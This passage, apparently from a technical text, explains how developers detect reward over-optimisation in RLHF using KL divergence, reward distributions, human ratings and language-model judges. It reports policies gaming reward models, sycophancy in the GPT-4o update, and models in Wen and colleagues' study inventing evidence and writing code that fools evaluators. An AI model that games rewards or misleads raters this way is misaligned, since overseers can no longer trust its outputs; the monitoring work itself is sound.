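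To make the assumption more realistic, the researchers remove the most extreme reference vectors before the test. This could also make the test flag more than 1% of ordinary responses, so it would be sensible to measure the rate on reference responses not used to estimate the vectors' mean and covariance.

In runs with a standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. The policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, also fell late in training. The researchers asked GPT-4 to identify hacked responses by looking for excessive caution, irrelevance, wordiness and repetition. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the responses it identified were consistently outliers in InfoRM's space. Plain Euclidean distance did not separate them well from normal responses, because it doesn't account for the vectors varying much more in some directions than in others.

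The statistic can monitor a policy trained against a different reward model, but developers still need InfoRM to compute it, because outliers in a standard reward model's internal space did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. The evidence also depends on labels from GPT-4 rather than human raters, and on a list of known exploits.

MOP measures how unusual a response is, and unusual responses can be good. If a policy learned to ask a clarifying question where the reference policy always guessed, MOP might flag its responses even if users preferred them. MOP can also miss an exploit that resembles the reference policy's normal responses, or miss one because InfoRM's vector leaves out the feature that makes the response bad.

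### An exploit in every response

All the diagnostics based only on the reward model's scores fail when an exploit raises every response's score by the same amount. Suppose one policy learns to end every answer with a sentence that adds 3 points to the answer's proxy reward and takes 0.5 from its true reward. Another policy improves its answers so that both rewards rise by 3 points on each one. If the two policies started from the same scores, they now have the same distribution of proxy rewards, and no calculation based on those scores can tell them apart. For both, the average and every percentile are 3 points higher, the spread within each prompt is unchanged, and the average for every type of prompt has risen by the same amount.

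The other diagnostics may help, but only with some exploits. An extra sentence would make answers longer, but probably not by enough to cause concern. A second reward model would expose the exploit unless it overrated the sentence too. MOP might rise for either policy, since both now write answers unlike the reference policy's. To tell which policy has improved, someone has to judge the answers by a standard that doesn't share the reward model's error.

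## What human ratings show and where they fail

Human ratings can provide a check on the reward model's score. Raters judge the answer itself, so an exploit that adds 3 points to the score won't raise the rating unless it also impresses the rater. If the reward model has failed to predict what people like, ratings will show it, as they did when Stiennon and colleagues' labellers marked down the over-optimised summaries. But a reward model learns from people's judgments, and it may have learned their mistakes too. If the policy exploits one of those mistakes, raters will make it as well, and the rating will rise along with the score.

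### Setting up the comparison

In the usual test, raters compare the current policy's response with one from a fixed earlier checkpoint, and the result depends heavily on which checkpoint is used. In the earlier three-response example, the final policy always gives the padded answer. Against the reference policy, which gives each answer a third of the time, it would win a third of comparisons, lose a third and tie a third, for a win rate of 50% if ties count as half a win. Average true reward has risen by 1.00, but the win rate doesn't reflect this because it measures how often one response is better, not by how much. Against checkpoint 2, where true reward was highest, the final policy's win rate would be only 28%. Developers checking whether training has gone too far should therefore compare the policy with their best earlier checkpoint as well as with the reference.

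Raters should not know which policy wrote which response, and they should see the responses in random order, because people may favour the one they read first. The prompts should be new to the policy but come from the same source as the training prompts. If they come from a different source, a poor result might only mean that the policy transfers badly to a different kind of question.

The raters should also be different people from those who labelled the training data. The reward model has learned the original labellers' personal quirks, and the same people would approve of an exploit that caters to those quirks. New raters don't share them, though they may share more common biases, especially if they work from the same instructions.

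Small changes to the procedure can help raters notice problems. Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down what they understood from each summary before reading the original post. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had already known what the summary was supposed to mean.

### How many ratings it takes

Suppose the true win rate is $p$ and developers want to distinguish it from 50%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), the number of comparisons they need is about

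$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

A win rate of 45% takes as many comparisons to detect as one of 55%. The formula assumes each comparison uses a different prompt, since several comparisons on one prompt give less information than the same number on separate prompts.

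Detecting a difference between two checkpoints takes far fewer comparisons when raters compare them directly than when they compare each with the reference. If one checkpoint wins 50% of comparisons against the reference and a later one wins 45%, detecting the fall takes about 1,570 comparisons per checkpoint, or 3,140 in total. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the later checkpoint would also win 45% of direct comparisons with the earlier one, so 780 comparisons would be enough.

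Careless or uncertain raters push these numbers up. If the new response is better in 55% of pairs but raters identify the better response only 77% of the time, the observed win rate is

$$0.77 \times 0.55 + 0.23 \times 0.45 \approx 52.7\%,$$

and the developers need about 2,700 comparisons. Asking several people about each pair is a poor solution. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority verdict of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If we treat agreement as accuracy, three ratings of one pair are worth only about 1.5 ratings of separate pairs. New pairs are the better use of the money as long as fresh responses are cheap.

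Win rates are nearly useless for finding rare exploits. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$, the exploit appeared in 0.54% of responses. Even if those responses lost every comparison, the win rate would fall by 0.27 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 270,000 comparisons. Reading responses works better, because one flagrant exploit is enough to start an investigation. A random sample of 100 responses has a 42% chance of containing at least one, since $1 - 0.9946^{100} \approx 0.42$. For a 95% chance, someone would have to read about 550, and they would still have to recognise the exploit when they saw it.

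### Length and other preferences

Long answers tend to look thorough, so a policy can gain in human ratings just by writing more. Stiennon and colleagues estimated this effect by fitting a logistic regression to their human comparisons. In symbols, it is

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\!\left(s_A - s_B + \gamma \ln\frac{L_A}{L_B}\right),$$

where $s$ is a fitted strength for each policy, $L$ is the length of its summary and $\gamma$ is the effect of length. Setting the last term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length. If $\gamma$ is 1 and policy A writes 20% more than policy B, for example, a raw win rate of 69% becomes 65%.

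This adjustment lowered the trained policies' win rates by about 5 points. Length accounted for roughly a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's lead over the supervised model of the same size. The researchers had also restricted the human-written summaries to between 24 and 48 tokens, so that the two groups overlapped enough in length for a fair comparison.

A length-controlled win rate isn't necessarily closer to true reward. If some of the extra words were useful, the adjustment removes a real improvement. It also doesn't correct for confidence, flattery or formatting, which would need their own terms.

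Surprising ratings can also be right, as when labellers notice a fault in the dataset. On news articles, the same researchers found that labellers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary, scoring them 6.23 against 5.54 out of 7. The opening sentences were about 50% longer, but at equal length their predicted score was 5.68, still slightly higher. In 20 of 143 sampled comparisons, labellers favoured the opening sentences by at least 3 points. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

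### Do raters and developers want the same thing?

In Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiments, labellers preferred summaries that copied sentences from the text, and the policy learned to produce them. The researchers thought these summaries were fairly poor, but the labellers approved of them, so the ratings did not reveal a problem.

Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, supervised their labellers much more closely. The researchers trained labellers on examples with explanations, answered their questions in a shared chat room, also gave 10–20% of each labeller's questions to others, and dismissed the weakest. On one set of comparisons, labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. On the ratings behind the paper's main results, labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time.

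Agreement ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending heavily on how difficult the comparison was and how skilled the labeller was. The hardest pairs were two summaries from the same trained policy. Developers would face similarly difficult pairs when comparing neighbouring checkpoints late in a run, when they most need to know whether quality is still rising.

High agreement between labellers and developers means that labellers are applying the developers' standard, but it can't reveal a mistake that both groups make. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how such a mistake spreads. If people tend to prefer responses that accept their premises, a reward model can learn to reward agreement, and training then amplifies agreement with false premises. New raters with the same tendency would score the resulting policy as an improvement.

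### Raters who approve wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared human ratings with known correct answers on two tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, a model of similar size wrote programs.

They trained the models with PPO. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and another on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for that problem and 0 otherwise, because the evaluators in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

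The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
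|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the Arena reward model, a change too small to mean much with 250 questions. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase.

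In the second row, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. Lower effort doesn't explain this, since readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full test set and the original model's program passed 58.3%, but the evaluator found a fault only in the original model's program.

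When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. They also tried to detect wrong programs automatically, using a classifier on the model's internal activations. The classifier did little better than guessing, although a similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model with a deliberately planted fault.

#### The challenge to the experiment

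Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious problems with the training, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the reading task, the program shortened the passages, and by GPT-4o's assessment 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models did not receive the passage. The policy therefore usually lacked the information to determine the right answer, and the reward model could score arguments only on whether they sounded plausible.

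Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena reward model. In the original set-up, proxy reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They then kept the newer model and the reasoning, but again cut the passage short for the policy and withheld it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall. So the missing text explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it can't fully explain the original decline, although they suggest in their summary that it does.

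Wen and colleagues reply to the critique in its forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that many developers cut long texts to save computation, and say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That situation is realistic, but their paper doesn't mention this choice and presents the training as a standard pipeline.

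I think the experiment is still good evidence about raters, but much weaker evidence about how often RLHF produces policies that mislead them. The evaluators approved many more wrong answers after training, even though they could read the passage. But the reading policy had little chance to earn reward by answering correctly. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, and program length was tightly limited. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these two flaws explained most of the effect in programming, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study.

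In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture accompanying Lambert's textbook, gives the example of a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. The model's reply described this as "incredibly powerful".

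OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

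OpenAI's offline evaluations, which ran the new model on fixed test sets, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the experts' unease and released the model.

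The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. It has since said it will treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

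The A/B tests were a poor check on this change. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in such tests, and the update had added the same kind of feedback to the reward. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, a policy trained on those clicks will also do well in a test that counts clicks from new users.

OpenAI published no reward curves or test scores and called its explanation an early assessment, so the episode doesn't establish over-optimisation in the strict sense. We also can't judge from it how reliable expert testers' unease is, because we know they were right this time but not how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

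### Experts, paid raters and users

Experts, paid raters and users measure different things, and developers lose information if they record all three as "human feedback". Experts can check facts, try unusual conversations and report a problem that nobody had thought to ask about. But they are few and expensive, and their impressions are hard to turn into a number. Ten experts who each read 50 responses could easily miss a five-point change in win rate.

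Paid raters can provide the hundreds or thousands of comparisons that such a change requires, and they all follow the same instructions, but their time and knowledge are limited. Assuming the usual ratio of about three words to four tokens, Wen and colleagues' readers would have had to read 1,250 words a minute just to finish the passage.

Users supply far more feedback than either group, on the questions they really ask, and they know best what they wanted. But only some users click, and a click records how an answer felt at the time. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that OpenAI told users it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. Measuring long-term satisfaction might not have revealed the problem either. Schechner's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model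 that people loved* (2026) reports that many users were devoted to GPT-4o, despite its sycophancy and the harms linked to some conversations, when OpenAI decided to retire it.

Blind comparisons don't protect against this, because voters can still reward an answer's style without knowing which model wrote it. Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until people have voted, yet in April 2025 a special chat version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place there. Lambert describes that version's answers as long, enthusiastic and full of emoji. The version Meta released ranked far lower when Arena tested it.

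### Language models as judges

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so many developers use a strong language model to choose between the responses instead. They can then afford thousands of comparisons at every checkpoint. If the judge model comes from a different company and isn't used in training, it is at least partly independent of the reward model.

More verdicts reduce random error but not bias. Suppose training lowers true reward by 0.8 points and raises the reward model's average overestimate by 2 points. If the judge makes the same errors at half the size, the judge's overestimate rises by 1 point, and the verdicts show a gain of 0.2. Collecting 50,000 verdicts would only make the developers more certain that the policy had improved, when it had become worse.

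Reward models and judges are likely to share errors, because both are usually language models that developers have trained on human preferences. Some reward models also learn directly from a judge's verdicts, as DeepSeek's helpfulness model did. Earlier comparisons with human preferences found that both kinds of model overvalue vague answers. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments with planted features, a policy that had learned to praise its own answers scored lower on two benchmarks but higher on one where a language model compared the answers. None of these results measures how closely a judge's errors match a particular reward model's during training, which developers would need to know.

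Lambert writes that preference tuning reliably improves scores on judge-based chat benchmarks, but that Chatbot Arena results and real use don't improve in proportion. In 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with one method scored above GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, but he says the result did not hold up in practice. Longer answers inflated scores so much that the AlpacaEval and WildBench benchmarks added corrections for length. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, chose to release a checkpoint that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning instead of others that chat judges scored higher.

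A judge can still reduce the number of human ratings needed. Developers can have the judge compare a very large set of response pairs, have people rate a random subset, and use the difference between the two sets of verdicts on that subset to correct the judge's overall result. With the judge's verdicts optimally weighted, this reduces the number of human ratings by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Suppose the judge and people agree on 80% of pairs, and each prefers the new policy about half the time. The correlation is then 0.6, so the 780 human comparisons fall by 36% to about 500. With 70% agreement, they fall only to about 655.

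The human-rated subset has to come from the current policy. A judge that agreed with people about the reference policy's answers may disagree with them about an exploit that became common later, and a correction based on earlier answers wouldn't account for this. The correction also only makes the judge's scores match the raters', so if the raters like being flattered, the corrected result will favour flattery.

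## Monitoring KL, the reward distribution and human ratings together

Human ratings are too slow to collect at every training step, and raters can share the reward model's mistakes. The training program can log KL divergence and the reward model's scores at every step with almost no extra computation. Developers need all three signals only if each adds information the other two lack. Two programs can compute very different KL values for the same policy, so KL needs some explanation first.

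### Estimating KL from samples

For a single response that the policy has just written, the usual estimate of KL is a sum over its tokens:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before token $t$. Researchers call this estimate K1. Its average over many responses approaches the true KL, but its value for one response can be far off.

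In the earlier two-response example, the reference policy writes A and B half the time each, the trained policy writes A 90% of the time, and the true KL is 0.37 nats. Treat A and B as single tokens and write $\rho$ for $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ at the sampled token. Four estimates then give these values:

| Estimate | Formula | Policy writes A | Policy writes B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | $-\ln\rho$ | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
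| K2 | $\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln\rho)^2$ | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| K3 | $\rho - 1 - \ln\rho$ | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |
| Exact sum over next tokens | $\sum \pi \ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

K1 is negative whenever the policy generates text that the reference policy was more likely to generate. True KL is never negative, so an occasional negative value usually means that the sample was small. K2 and K3 can't go negative, but K2's average differs from the true KL.

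The earlier results on gradients showed that a KL estimate can be good for monitoring but bad for training. K2 is the reverse, with the wrong average but the right gradient, according to *KDRL* (2025), which combines RL with imitation of a teacher model. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, training collapsed when K3 was put into the reward instead of the loss.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes the method in the last row. The method calculates the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response, using every token in the vocabulary. The only remaining randomness comes from which earlier tokens the policy sampled. The estimate is never negative, and its variance is never higher than K1's.

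One test compared K1 with the exact sum on a GPT-2 model tuned to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts. The average KL was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.16 nats for K1 and 0.11 for the exact sum. If 0.16 is the error of an average over all 512 prompts, K1 is typically off by about 3.6 nats for a single response and by about 0.45 for the average of a batch of 64.

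K3 did much worse in this test, with a standard deviation of 2.54 and an average of 6.28, which was too low. Amini and colleagues applied it to whole responses, where $\rho$ can be enormous. A negative review that the old model often wrote but the new one almost never writes can dominate the average if it appears. Training libraries usually apply K3 token by token, where the ratios stay closer to 1, and *A Comedy of Estimators* describes that version as less noisy than K1.

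All four estimates are valid only if the current policy generated the tokens. The documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, warns that K3 does not estimate KL in either direction if the tokens came from any other source. K3 would still be non-negative and look plausible, so the problem would not show on its chart. It might show on K1's chart, because a negative K1 average over a large batch suggests that something other than the current policy produced the responses.

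### KL per token and per response

The KL value on a chart also depends on whether the program sums KL over tokens or averages it. *KDRL* adds up the estimates for all tokens in a group and divides by the number of tokens, so longer responses count for more. If one response has 100 tokens and a total KL of 10 nats, and another has 900 tokens and a total of 18 nats, the average is 14 nats per response but 0.028 nats per token.

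Per-token KL can fall while the policy moves further from the reference. If answers grow from 200 to 400 tokens and their total KL rises from 20 to 30 nats, per-token KL drops from 0.1 to 0.075. Developers should therefore log both total KL and response length.

A KL threshold is hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it applies per token or to the whole response. Sample code by von Csefalvay prints a warning when KL exceeds 0.5, and applies this default to logs from several kinds of trainer. For a 200-token response, 0.5 nats in total is a tiny change, while 0.5 nats per token adds up to 100. He also notes that TRL's GRPO trainer logs KL only if $\beta$ is above zero, so developers who drop the penalty would also lose the measurement unless they calculate it separately.

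### What KL misses

KL measures how far a policy has moved but not whether it has improved. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* notes that some changes raise KL without affecting either proxy or gold reward, while a very small, well-targeted change can substantially alter behaviour.

Suppose an answer has 20 places where two words would do equally well. The reference policy chooses each word half the time, and the trained policy chooses one of them 95% of the time. Each place adds 0.495 nats, so the answer's KL is 9.9 nats even though its meaning hasn't changed.

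Suppose the reference policy agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time and the trained policy agrees 90% of the time. If the rest of each answer is written as the reference policy would have written it, this change adds only 1.1 nats of KL. If a tenth of prompts contain a false claim, average KL rises by 0.11 nats, which is easy to miss in a noisy chart. In their survey, Wang and colleagues give a sycophantic tone as an example of such a low-KL exploit and list KL tracking as mainly suited to detecting large overall shifts.

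KL values also don't carry over between optimisation methods, so a limit that developers set using best-of-$n$ would stop PPO too early.

KL may be more useful for predicting the loss of other skills. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) in which forgetting of earlier tasks correlated strongly with KL ($R^2 = 0.96$). They measured KL only on data from the new task, so developers could estimate forgetting without testing every old skill. They calculated KL with the initial policy first, the reverse of the usual order in RLHF, so the KL that developers usually chart may not predict forgetting as well.

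### Whether each signal is needed

A signal is useful if two runs can match on the other two and still require different decisions. The three pairs of runs below are hypothetical examples.

| What differs | One run | The other run | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 65% win rate | 45% win rate | KL of 30 nats, identical reward distributions |
| Reward distribution | Every response gains 1 point | 97% of responses gain 0.7 points and 3% gain 10 | KL of 30 nats, 60% win rate, nearly equal average reward |
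| KL | 15 nats | 120 nats | 62% win rate, identical reward distributions |

The pair of runs with different ratings shows why human ratings are useful. As in the earlier example of an exploit in every response, only an outside judgement can distinguish the two runs. That judgement need not be human. A test of correct answers would also work, as would a language-model judge that didn't share the reward model's errors.

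In the pair with different reward distributions, suppose the responses gaining 10 points contain an exploit and lose every comparison. The overall win rate would still be 60% if the remaining 97% won about 62% of theirs. The exploit has done little harm so far, but training will probably make it more common, so the developers should deal with it before continuing.

The developers could also have found this exploit by reading a random sample of responses, since a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including it. If the exploit appeared in only 0.3% of responses, that chance would be 26%, whereas sorting by score would put it near the top. The case therefore shows that reward scores make rare exploits much easier to find, but not that developers need the scores to find them.

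The case for KL is weaker. The policy at 120 nats may have forgotten more, or it may just have changed its wording, so its developers should test skills that the training prompts don't cover. Developers who already test those skills at every checkpoint would learn little more from KL. For others, a large rise in KL is a useful reason to run the tests.

KL is more informative alongside the reward scores. If the reference policy's scores are normally distributed, the earlier limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ means average reward can rise by at most 2 standard deviations at a KL of 2 nats. If it has risen by 3, the scores must have had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and training has made responses from that tail more common. Those responses may be exceptionally good or badly overrated, so someone should read them.

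### Patterns and what to check

Each pattern below has more than one explanation, so it should lead to a check before developers change the training.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Alternative | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and ratings improve while KL grows steadily | The policy is getting better | Raters and the reward model share a bias | Test factual accuracy and skills outside the training prompts |
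| Reward rises mainly in the upper tail while ratings fall | An exploit works on some prompts | Raters saw harder prompts, or the fall is sampling error | Have people rate the highest-scoring responses separately |
| Reward jumps while KL stays nearly flat | The reward model overrates a small change, such as a stock closing sentence | The prompt mix changed, or the small change really helps | Rescore both checkpoints on fixed prompts and read the differences |
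| KL rises while reward stays flat | The policy is drifting in ways the reward model doesn't score | The policy has changed its wording, or longer answers have raised total KL | Compare per-token KL and length, then test other skills |
| All three look good while factual accuracy drops | Raters and the reward model both favour confident or agreeable answers | The accuracy test covers a skill that training didn't exercise | Have experts check facts in answers to the training prompts |

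When reward jumps while KL stays nearly flat, developers can also test the reward model directly. Wang and colleagues describe Evaluator Stress Tests, which make controlled edits to a policy's responses, some changing only the formatting and others damaging the meaning. If the score changes a lot after formatting edits but little after edits that damage the meaning, the recent gain in reward is suspect.

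The last pattern is the most serious problem for joint monitoring because none of the three signals would prompt anyone to investigate. Wang and colleagues cite work in which stronger models looked aligned on qualities a weak supervisor could judge but sacrificed others it couldn't. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, human approval rose while correctness hardly improved. Developers therefore need a separate test for any important quality raters can't reliably assess.

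### A worked run

In this invented run, raters compare each checkpoint with the reference policy, and the reference policy's average reward is 0.

| KL (nats) | Mean reward | 99th percentile of reward | Gap between them | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 58% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 64% |
| 60 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 61% |
| 150 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 45% |

The developers should keep the 20-nat checkpoint. If they chose by average reward, they would pick the 150-nat checkpoint, which raters like less than the initial policy.

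As KL rose from 5 to 20 nats, mean reward rose by 0.5 and the 99th percentile by 0.8. From 20 to 60 nats, the mean rose by 0.5 again, but the 99th percentile rose by 2.4. Developers who logged percentiles at every step could have noticed the tail growing before they rated the 60-nat checkpoint. They would have had no such warning from mean reward, which rises only a little more slowly against $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ after 20 nats.

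The win rate fell from 64% to 61% over the same interval. With 400 comparisons at each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{400} + \frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{400}} \approx 3.4 \text{ points}.$$

A 3-point fall is smaller than one standard error, so it could easily be chance. With 2,000 comparisons at each checkpoint, the standard error is 1.53 points and the fall is 1.96 standard errors, almost exactly the usual 5% threshold for significance. This calculation puts the result just past the threshold, but another common version of the test, which pools the two win rates, puts it just short.

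Comparing the two checkpoints directly would again require fewer comparisons. The 20-nat policy should win about 53.2% of them, and detecting that advantage with 80% power would take about 1,900 comparisons, versus about 8,200 if each checkpoint were compared separately with the reference.

Because the tail of the reward distribution is growing, rating the highest-reward responses separately may reveal the problem with even fewer comparisons. Suppose the 5% of the 60-nat policy's responses with the highest rewards win only 20% of comparisons, and the other 95% win 63.2%. The overall win rate is then 61%, as in the table. With 100 comparisons from each group, the difference would be 43 points with a standard error of about 6, so 200 comparisons would reveal a problem that 4,000 ordinary ones could barely detect.

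Even without this test, the developers have little reason to prefer the 60-nat checkpoint. Its ratings are no better, its KL is three times as high, and its highest reward model scores exceed those from earlier in the run by much more.

### What researchers have tested

No published study seems to have compared joint monitoring of KL, the reward distribution and human ratings with monitoring any one of them alone. The case for joint monitoring rests on arguments like those above and experiments with individual signals.

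*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) looked for ways to track the quality of PPO training without human or GPT-4 evaluation. In plain PPO, neither average reward nor training loss showed whether a run was going well, and the distribution of rewards gradually developed a long tail. KL, response length and perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) were more informative. The researchers chose these measures by comparing good and bad policies. That is a sensible way to find candidates, but it doesn't show how well they would work on new runs.

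In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested stopping rules in a simulation of a computing platform that runs many training jobs. Their program stops a job when its score on a separate evaluation falls twice in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. It caught 99.3% of the over-optimised runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule based on the training loss levelling off caught only 38.3% and wrongly stopped 24.7%.

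These figures are probably much too optimistic for real training. Zhang and colleagues gave 60% of the simulated RLHF jobs a quality curve that peaks and then falls, and the rest one that keeps rising, so a rule that looks for falling quality was bound to do well. If quality had levelled off instead, three noisy evaluations would have come out in falling order by chance one time in six. The simulation also included no KL measurements or human ratings.

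To test stopping rules properly, researchers would need to train many policies against several reward models and fix the rules in advance. They could then compare the true quality of the checkpoints selected under each rule, using expert ratings or known answers that were not used in any of the rules.

### A monitoring schedule

Until such a test exists, cost is a reasonable basis for deciding how often to check each signal.

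- At every step, log total KL, KL per token, response length and the reward percentiles. A batch of 256 responses has only two or three above its 99th percentile, so it is better to calculate that percentile over the last 5,000 or so.
- At regular intervals, score a fixed set of prompts to rule out changes in the prompt mix.
- Collect ratings at checkpoints spaced evenly in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, such as 5, 20, 45, 80 and 125 nats. Early gains in reward are roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, so this puts more checks where reward changes quickly for each nat.
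- At each of these checkpoints, rate about 400 random responses and 100 more from those with the highest rewards.
- Test factual accuracy and other important skills on the same checkpoints. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks, which measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

KL can level off while the policy is still learning an exploit, so developers shouldn't schedule human ratings by KL alone. They should also collect ratings after a set number of training steps, or when the gap between the 99th percentile and the mean reward doubles. The doubling rule is an untested suggestion, so meeting it is a reason to collect ratings early but not a reason to stop the run.

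Checking too rarely can make the ratings useless for deciding when to stop a run. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating every 30% saved less than 1%.

Raw scores aren't comparable between prompts, so developers should choose the highest-reward responses by how far each one exceeds the reference policy's average on the same prompt. They also have to leave the extra ratings of these responses out of the overall win rate, or weight them to reflect the small share of responses they represent.

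### Responding to a warning

The first step is usually to roll back to the best-rated checkpoint. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, policies that had over-optimised in one round often failed to recover later, so continuing from a damaged policy is risky. The changes to make before restarting depend on what caused the over-optimisation.

- Raise $\beta$ if quality fell across most prompts as KL grew. If scores are roughly normal and training converges, KL is proportional to $1/\beta^2$, so bringing it down from 60 nats to 20 takes a $\beta$ about 1.7 times as large. This limits how far the policy goes but leaves the reward model's errors in place.
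- Lower $w$ for one reward if the policy is exploiting that reward at the expense of others. With a single reward, raise $\beta$ instead, because GRPO's standardisation can cancel a change in $w$.
- Relabel and retrain the reward model if raters reject its highest-scoring responses. Those comparisons are exactly the data it lacked. Developers should keep some of them back to check that the new model ranks them correctly.

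If experts find false claims that ordinary raters missed, developers need to give raters more time or better sources before retraining, or add a reward for accuracy. A new reward model has a new scale, so they must rescore the reference policy and saved checkpoints before comparing percentiles again.

### Objections to joint monitoring

Human ratings alone would have picked the right checkpoint in the worked run, but 400 ratings were too few to show whether quality had begun to fall by 60 nats. With thousands of ratings at every checkpoint, a developer would rarely need KL or reward scores to choose between checkpoints. The other signals would still help with repairing the run, because ratings don't show which responses to read or whether a problem comes from the reward model.

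Cost is a stronger objection for small teams. Evaluating five checkpoints with 500 human comparisons each takes 2,500 in total. That is a modest expense for a developer who has already paid for tens of thousands of comparisons to train a reward model, but not for a developer who downloaded one for free. The latter could use a language-model judge for most comparisons and save human ratings for the highest-scoring responses and the final choice of checkpoint.

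Choosing checkpoints by their ratings also puts some optimisation pressure on the ratings. If four checkpoints are equally good and each gets 400 comparisons, the best observed win rate will be about 2.5 points too high on average, because the developer picked the luckiest result. With ten checkpoints, the excess is about 3.8 points. Collecting fresh ratings for the chosen checkpoint corrects this error.

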